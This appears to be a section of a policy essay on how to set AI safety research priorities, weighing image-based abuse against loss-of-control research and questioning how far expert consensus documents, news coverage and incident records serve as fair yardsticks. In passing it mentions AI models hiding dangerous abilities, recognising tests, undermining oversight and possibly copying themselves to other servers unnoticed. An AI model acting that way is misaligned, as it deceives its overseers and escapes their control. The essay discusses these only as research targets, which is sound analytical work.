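The best argument for more research starts with the children who have already been targeted, because UNICEF's figure for them does not depend on a forecast about future AI. Measuring the harm properly would be fairly cheap, and the problem of open-weight models is unsolved. There is also a question of fairness. *Ethics and health research priority setting* argues that the choice of research predictably affects who benefits, and that funders should ask how to share resources fairly among those people. A funder might reasonably accept averting a little less total harm to help children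 whom other programmes overlook.

The best argument against more research funding for image-based abuse is that it would relieve the pressure on people who could act now. Platforms can install detectors, app stores can remove "nudification" apps, and governments can enforce laws, all without more research. On balance, a small budget for image-based abuse within AI safety research looks easier to defend than a small budget for the problem as a whole. The main exceptions are work on safeguards for open-weight models and surveys that show whether countermeasures are working.

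### Where the comparison with medicine fails

Statisticians can estimate the burden of a disease from death certificates, surveys and hospital records. These estimates are uncertain, especially for poor countries, but they describe deaths and illnesses that have occurred, and they should eventually fall if a treatment works. With loss of control over AI, the first signs are observable, but the harm that would justify most of the spending has only been forecast. Nobody can plot that harm against research budgets, and if it never occurs, its absence won't show whether the research helped.

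Image-based abuse is more like a disease in that researchers can count its victims, but they would still need to agree on how to measure the harm. The abuse would rank near the bottom by deaths or financial losses, much as depression looks unimportant when only deaths are counted. DALYs would capture more of the harm if victims became ill, but they were not designed to measure humiliation or the loss of control over one's own image.

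Medicine also faces risks that are forecast rather than observed, and comparing funding with past deaths is a poor way to judge spending on them. After the terrorist attacks and anthrax incidents of 2001, the NIH expanded its research on bioterrorism. *Setting Research Priorities to Reduce Almost One Million Deaths from Birth Asphyxia* contrasts more than $1.9 billion for biodefence with about $700 million for conditions around birth. Judged by past deaths, the biodefence figure would look far too high. It may have been, but the comparison can't show that, because the money was meant to prevent future attacks or limit their damage.

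COVID-19 shows the opposite danger. In the data Schmallenbach and colleagues used, respiratory infections and tuberculosis caused about 8% of the global burden in 2019 and 16% in 2021. Targets matched to the 2019 burden would have been about half the size needed to match the burden two years later. Scientists responded quickly once the pandemic began, but by then millions of people were already ill.

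An invented example shows how much a forecast can matter. A funder has to choose between an improved detector for abusive images and a test for models that hide dangerous abilities. Each would cost $1 million and help with only one risk.

| | Image detector | Test for hidden abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (*p*) | 50% | 20% |
| Chance nobody else would do it in time (*n*) | 40% | 50% |
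| Share of harm where people would adopt it (*u*) | 20% | 40% |
| Fraction of that harm it would prevent (*r*) | 10% | 1% |
| Fraction of all expected harm averted | 0.4% | 0.04% |

The detector averts ten times as large a fraction of the harm it targets, so the test is the better choice only if loss of control has more than ten times the expected harm of image-based abuse. If the abuse causes 100 units of harm and loss of control would cause a million, the two grants are equally good when the chance of loss of control is 1 in 1,000. An expert who puts the chance at 1 in 10 should consider the test 100 times as valuable as the detector, while one who puts it at 1 in 10,000 should consider the detector ten times as valuable as the test.

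Both experts can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about where the money should go. Counting papers more carefully would not resolve that disagreement, but threat models might, because the experts could then argue about specific steps, such as whether an AI system could copy itself to another company's computers and keep running there unnoticed.

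## Checking whether the consensus is a fair standard

A gap is only as convincing as the list used to identify it. The two consensus documents were written by people with their own employers, specialities and disagreements, who could only write about what they knew at the time. Any of these could make the list a misleading standard, however carefully the analyst counts papers and chooses weights.

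### People on both sides of the comparison

Some people who helped write the standard also help decide what researchers work on. The 2025 Singapore Consensus (Song et al.) lists a contributor from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that funds research, and one from the British funding agency ARIA. Three more came from the UK's AI Security Institute, which does its own research and leads the Alignment Project's grants. Eleven of just over 100 individual contributors gave OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta or xAI as their affiliation.

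The 2026 list again includes someone from the UK institute. It also has six people from those American companies and four from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body behind the AI Safety Fund, was an ordinary contributor in 2025 and sat on the steering committee in 2026.

The UK institute also houses the secretariat that provides operational support for the International AI Safety Report, according to the PR Newswire release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. David Dalrymple, the ARIA contributor in Singapore, also co-wrote the 2025 Report, which Bengio chaired.

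Judging a funder's grants against a consensus document can be circular. If the funder's staff helped write the document's list of priorities, the grants may match the list only because both reflect the staff's views.

A simple model shows what this would do to a gap. Let *a* be a problem's actual share of research and *v* the share that a fully independent panel would give it. Suppose insiders set the target *t* somewhere between the two, because they partly take the field's present habits as the norm:

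*t* = *ka* + (1 − *k*)*v*

Here *k* runs from 0 (no influence of present habits) to 1 (nothing else matters). The gap the analyst measures is then

*a* − *t* = (1 − *k*)(*a* − *v*)

If a problem gets 10% of research, the independent panel would give it 30%, and *k* is 0.5, then the target is 20%. The analyst finds a shortfall of 10 percentage points when the real one is 20. If *k* is 1, she finds no gap for any problem, however badly the field divides its effort. But as long as *k* is below 1, this bias can't turn a shortfall into an excess. A gap that appears despite the insiders' influence is therefore more trustworthy than a finding of no gap.

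Insiders can also be biased in the other direction. People who have spent ten years on a subject tend to think it deserves more money. If specialists push a target up to 25% when an independent panel would set it at 10%, the analyst will report a shortfall that isn't real. The analyst can't tell from the contributor lists which bias is stronger or who wrote which paragraph.

The best defence of the insiders is that they know the most. Company researchers have seen tests that outsiders haven't, and funders know which proposals they turn down. The contributors also took part as individuals, and a purely self-serving group would probably have left out the 2026 edition's complaints about weak market incentives and the neglect of AI's effects on society. This defence is strong for the small topics on the list, which have few insiders to promote them. It is weaker for interpretability or alignment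 training, where many of the contributors may have built their careers.

An analyst who takes her weights from a survey can test for this by recalculating the targets without the respondents who work for companies, government institutes or funders, and seeing whether any gap changes sign. The survey by O'Brien and colleagues has only about five ratings per topic, so excluding those respondents might leave too few answers to average.

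She also shouldn't treat the two documents as independent evidence. Besides Bengio, three members of the 2026 Singapore steering committee (Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang) are among the senior advisers that Bengio and colleagues list for the 2026 Report. Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, two of the three lead writers of the 2026 Consensus, also worked on the Report, and the first Consensus used the Report as a source. If both documents include loss of control, their agreement is closer to the opinion of one group than of two.

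### Harms that other people would weigh more

A group with a different background might have made a different list. The comparison of AI ethics and AI safety research by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh gives some idea of what it would contain. Their ethics papers are the complete proceedings of the field's two main conferences since 2018. Safety research has no such conference of its own, so they combined an earlier collection of papers with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. (The two sets are almost the same size, at 1,775 and 1,780 papers, but this doesn't show that the fields are.)

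The ethics papers are almost alone in discussing racial disparity, facial recognition, software that manages workers, and automated decisions that people cannot challenge. The safety papers are almost alone in discussing catastrophic risk, AI systems that improve themselves, collusion between agents, and hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. A list by ethics researchers would therefore give more weight to several harms that the 2026 Report left out of its scope, such as bias and environmental damage.

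The two groups rarely discuss each other's concerns. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score how directly each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Of the papers whose full text they could get, 95.4% scored low on both. Of the other 163, 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 brought them together on a shared problem, and 32 criticized the other field's perspective.

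These scores are less certain than they look. When the researchers scored a subset of papers themselves, their agreement with the model, corrected for chance, was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their scores where they found the reasons justified, so the higher figures don't measure independent agreement. People can also leave a topic out of a paper without being hostile to it. Someone testing whether a robot handles unusual sensor data, for example, has no particular reason to discuss discrimination in mortgage lending.

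Still, the split means that a panel's make-up can determine its target. Suppose safety specialists would give research on bias 5% of the total and ethics specialists would give it 35%. A panel with nine safety specialists for every ethics specialist would set an average target of 8%, while an evenly split panel would set it at 20%. If bias research actually received 12%, it would exceed the first panel's target but fall short of the second's. Panel make-up would probably matter less for misuse and interpretability, which both fields study.

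Journalists weigh AI risks differently again. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected English-language news articles from six countries, dated January 2022 to October 2024. They used GPT-4o to summarise the negative effects of AI in each article and sort them into the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. They found 36,793 negative effects in 12,385 articles. The table shows the percentage of each country's articles that covered each of four domains. An article can count under more than one.

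| Country | Society, economy and environment | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 34.5 | 38.6 | 20.5 | 21.9 |
| India | 28.9 | 34.5 | 15.5 | 16.4 |
| Israel | 25.1 | 34.9 | 25.9 | 15.4 |
| South Africa | 44.6 | 32.5 | 24.2 | 18.9 |
| United Kingdom | 36.8 | 38.0 | 21.2 | 18.4 |
| United States | 37.3 | 31.1 | 20.2 | 19.5 |

Allaham and colleagues find that malicious use ranks second in news coverage, behind harms to society, the economy and the environment, but third in the documents in the MIT repository. Misinformation ranks last of the seven domains in those documents but gets more emphasis in the news. A yardstick based on news would therefore raise the targets for jobs, inequality, the environment and misuse, at least compared with the 2026 Report's short list of systemic risks.

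The top of the news ranking depends on how countries are weighted, though. Nearly two thirds of the articles are American, and the United States has the lowest percentage for malicious use. If each country counts equally, malicious use averages 34.9% and moves just ahead of the social, economic and environmental harms, which average 34.5%. The comparison with the MIT repository also needs care, because its documents classify risks and don't measure how much research anyone has done on them.

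News coverage would be an especially poor standard for some harms. Only 9.3% of the articles covered overreliance on AI and the loss of human agency, the lowest figure for any domain. Chalkidis and Søgaard found that technical conferences also neglected this kind of harm, so an analyst who weighted harms by their news coverage would conclude that the conferences gave it about the right amount of attention.

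The division of work with other panels is a good defence of the 2026 Report's scope, but it doesn't justify a critic in treating the eight headings as a complete list. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) made the related complaint that the 2025 edition didn't discuss how complete its list of risks was or how they were chosen. The 2026 edition does explain its narrower scope, and its acknowledgements name Dobbe among the informal reviewers. But it doesn't explain why each of the eight risks got a heading and other risks at the frontier did not.

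### What consensus does to disputed risks

Climate scientists have argued for years over whether the search for agreement hides the worst possibilities. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, wrote that governments now needed a full exploration of uncertainty from the IPCC more than they needed consensus. Their main example was sea level, detailed in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*, which reprints much of the article. The IPCC's summary that year projected a rise of 18 to 59 cm by 2100. This range left out the possibility that ice in Greenland and West Antarctica would start to flow into the sea much faster, which the models of the time could not represent. The West Antarctic ice sheet alone holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 metres.

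The upper end of the range was lower than in the previous assessment, even though rapid changes in the ice had already affected sea level. The summary mentioned that the ice could contribute more, but Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that policymakers remember the numbers and forget the caveats.

They also described a case where experts had missed a mechanism. From 1974, scientists projected how fast the ozone layer would thin, but nearly all their models omitted chemical reactions that most researchers had dismissed. In 1985 other scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica, and the omitted reactions turned out to explain it.

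Oppenheimer knew the process firsthand as a lead author of several IPCC reports, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Climate scientist questions consensus process*. *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a letter replying to the article by Oppenheimer and colleagues, called several of the article's statements misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. Oppenheimer and colleagues had acknowledged that the full chapters set out the uncertainties. Anyone who uses a consensus document as a yardstick should therefore read the chapters as well as the summary.

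The two AI documents differ in how exposed they are to this problem. *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, Hulme's chapter on the IPCC, notes an old ambiguity about whether a consensus text states only what everyone can accept or covers the full range of expert opinion. The International AI Safety Report aims for the full range. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line but have no such power over the Report, which does mention human extinction. The Singapore Consensus gathers points of broad agreement, so a topic that a few experts consider vital and the rest consider a distraction could easily be reduced to one vague sentence.

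Disagreement is also a problem when the analyst needs a single number. Suppose nine experts put the chance of some catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and the tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The median, or middle answer, is 0.1%. The mean is 1.09%, almost 11 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from one person. The choice between them determines whether a target ignores the dissenter or mostly follows her. The analyst should calculate both and say which one the claim depends on.

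Sceptics object, conversely, that an official document makes speculation seem better supported than it is. When loss of control appears beside fraud in a report with advisers from over 30 countries, a reader may assume that the evidence for the two is similar. Some of the ethics papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reviewed argue that fears of losing control depend on AI systems having abilities they often lack, or that talk of extinction distracts from the people AI already harms.

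In its defense, the Report says plainly how uncertain the risk is. It would also be odd for a yardstick for research to leave the risk out until the evidence was strong, since research is how that evidence would be found. The charge is now weaker for the early stages of the problem, which were already interfering with safety tests by July 2026. The charge is still a fair warning about extinction, for which there are no comparable observations.

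Dobbe's criticism, which fits neither camp, draws on system safety, an engineering discipline that treats accidents as the product of machines, people and organisations acting together. On this view a language model, like a brake pedal, is neither safe nor unsafe by itself, and he calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. He welcomes the Report's mention of system safety but objects that the idea is missing from its executive summary. If he is right, a field could meet every target for technical research and still be working on too small a part of the problem. The Consensus lists the assessment of system safety as a topic, but by excluding policy research it leaves out much of what Dobbe wants.

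The headings of the 2026 Report don't fully reflect the priorities of its own chair, Yoshua Bengio. In Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio*, he says that people pay too little attention to how AI could help companies build monopolies or politicians hold on to power. Yet the Report has no heading for the concentration of power.

Hulme describes the philosopher Boaz Miller's three conditions under which a consensus is a sign of knowledge: the experts share standards of evidence, different lines of evidence point the same way, and the experts come from diverse social backgrounds. The consensus that people use AI to make abusive sexual images meets the first two conditions well, since surveys, police cases and victims' accounts all support it. Claims about loss of control meet them less well, because experts disagree about how much a laboratory test shows about real use, and there is little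 other evidence to compare with such tests. On the third condition, both documents involved people from many countries, but the overlap between their teams and the divide between safety and ethics research suggest that the experts are less diverse than the number of countries implies.

Consensus also has advantages. Hulme gives the example of the IPCC's early estimate that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 °C, which gave everyone in the policy debate the same starting point. The AI documents contain no such agreed range for the chance of losing control. The 2025 Report's contributors hoped it would help the world "move towards greater consensus" (quoted in Knott's lecture slides, *2025 AI Safety Report*), so they saw agreement partly as something still to be reached.

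Some of the remedies proposed for the IPCC would make an AI consensus much more useful as a yardstick. Contributors could vote on priorities or publish a minority report. Oppenheimer and colleagues suggested short special reports, perhaps by competing teams. If two teams listed AI safety priorities without seeing each other's drafts, an analyst could place more trust in the topics on both lists and treat the others as open questions. Hulme cites an experiment in which similarly qualified groups of experts reached quite different conclusions from the same evidence, so the lists might well differ.

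### The 2025 lists and the events of 2026

Events in the year after the first Consensus provide a rough test of whether the experts had focused on the right problems. According to the revised edition of July 2026, misuse had grown steeply, above all in cyberattacks and sexual images, and AI incidents were affecting millions of people. The table compares the main developments described in that edition with the two documents from 2025.

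| Development by mid-2026 | Place in the 2025 documents | Foreseen? |
|---|---|---|
| More cyberattacks with AI | Own heading in the Report, example of a dangerous ability in the Consensus | Yes |
| More fake sexual images | Under fake content in the Report | Yes |
| Models that rival specialists on some tests of biological and chemical knowledge | Own heading in the Report | Yes |
| Rapid spread of AI agents | Named in the Consensus as a source of major new risks, but without a section | Partly |
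| Models that recognise tests or undermine oversight | Under loss of control in both | Partly |
| Harm to users' mental health | No heading in either | No |

Four of the six developments need some qualification. The experts expected cyberattacks, but we can't tell from a heading whether they expected the abrupt jump in the number of software flaws that new models found. They knew that companies were building agents, yet the first Consensus had no section on keeping agents safe. They listed loss of control, but mostly as a future danger, and by 2026 it was already making ordinary safety tests less reliable. Emotional dependence on chatbots is the clearest miss, and the Report corrected it within about a year.

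This is a good record, though broad headings make it look better than it is. "Cyber offence" would have been a correct forecast in almost any year. The 2025 Report had thirteen such headings, so most surprises would have fallen under one of them. The experts also gave no proportions, so nobody can check whether they had those right. A fairer test would need predictions that could turn out wrong, such as which kind of incident would grow fastest. Even a perfect list would not have stopped the incidents that companies could have prevented with existing methods.

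Even a good list goes out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. A funder choosing a one-year project on agents should check recent events as well as the latest edition, but someone with a ten-year plan can worry less about a missing update.

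The first Singapore meeting took place in April 2025, after researchers had begun many of the papers that conferences accepted that year. A mismatch between the 2025 papers and the Consensus therefore doesn't show that researchers ignored it. An analyst can use the list to describe the mismatch, but to find out whether researchers responded, she has to look at work that began after the list came out.

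### Other standards

**Incident records** would add evidence of harm that has already happened. The AI Incident Database collects reports of AI failures from around the world. Allaham and colleagues used 2,724 news articles about 529 of its incidents to choose search terms for their study. An analyst can use such records to spot a new kind of harm before the next consensus document appears.

But much of this material comes from journalists, so the number of records depends on what they can see and want to report. Suppose deepfake fraud and the loss of professional skills each harm 1,000 people in a year. If reporters cover 20% of the fraud cases and 1% of the cases of lost skills, the database will contain 200 records of fraud and 10 of lost skills. Weights based on those records would make fraud look 20 times as important. Incident records would also give a target of zero to any catastrophe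 that hasn't happened yet.

Political differences can also make totals of media coverage misleading. Allaham and colleagues found that 43.1% of the articles in right-leaning American outlets covered malicious use, the highest figure for any political group. But many of these articles were about governments using AI to promote left-wing views, while left-leaning outlets worried about AI spreading far-right propaganda. An analyst who saw only the totals might take both kinds of coverage as a call for more research on fraud and cyberattacks.

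Using the **MIT AI Risk Repository** as the standard would restore bias, privacy and environmental harm, which the 2026 Report dropped. Its breadth makes it a good check on coverage, but it is a poor source of weights because it shows only how many documents mention a risk. When Allaham and colleagues used it, 71% of its documents mentioned malicious use and 46% mentioned misinformation, but that doesn't mean malicious use is one and a half times as harmful. People who compile such lists read each other's work, so a risk can become common through repetition. The repository also isn't fully independent of the Consensus, since Song and colleagues name the work of Slattery, the repository's lead author, among the sources of their first draft.

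Another expert panel would have the same difficulty. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions, and its first report came out in summer 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The panel could broaden the range of countries and harms considered, but Bengio co-chairs it too, with the journalist Maria Ressa, and its report repeats the warning that clear evidence may come too late to act on. If all three documents agreed about a risk, the analyst would still need to check how many separate groups had reached that view.

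Public surveys would give a say to people who bear the risks but have no seat on a panel. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) lists privacy violations and cybersecurity threats among the public's common concerns about AI, so a survey might raise the target for privacy. According to the same study, gaps in public understanding can produce unfounded fears.

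Survey answers also depend on what people have heard about. Kieslich, Lünich and Došenović (2022) argue in *Ever heard of ethical AI?*, a study of Germany, that the public is very unlikely to think of ethical problems with AI if the media don't report them. A survey and an incident database may therefore agree only because both reflect news coverage, which is another kind of circularity.

Surveys are more useful for questions of value than for questions of fact. Most people can't judge whether an AI system could copy itself to another company's servers, but they can judge whether a harm to children should count for more than an equal financial loss to a bank. Expertise in machine learning gives panel members no special authority on the second question.
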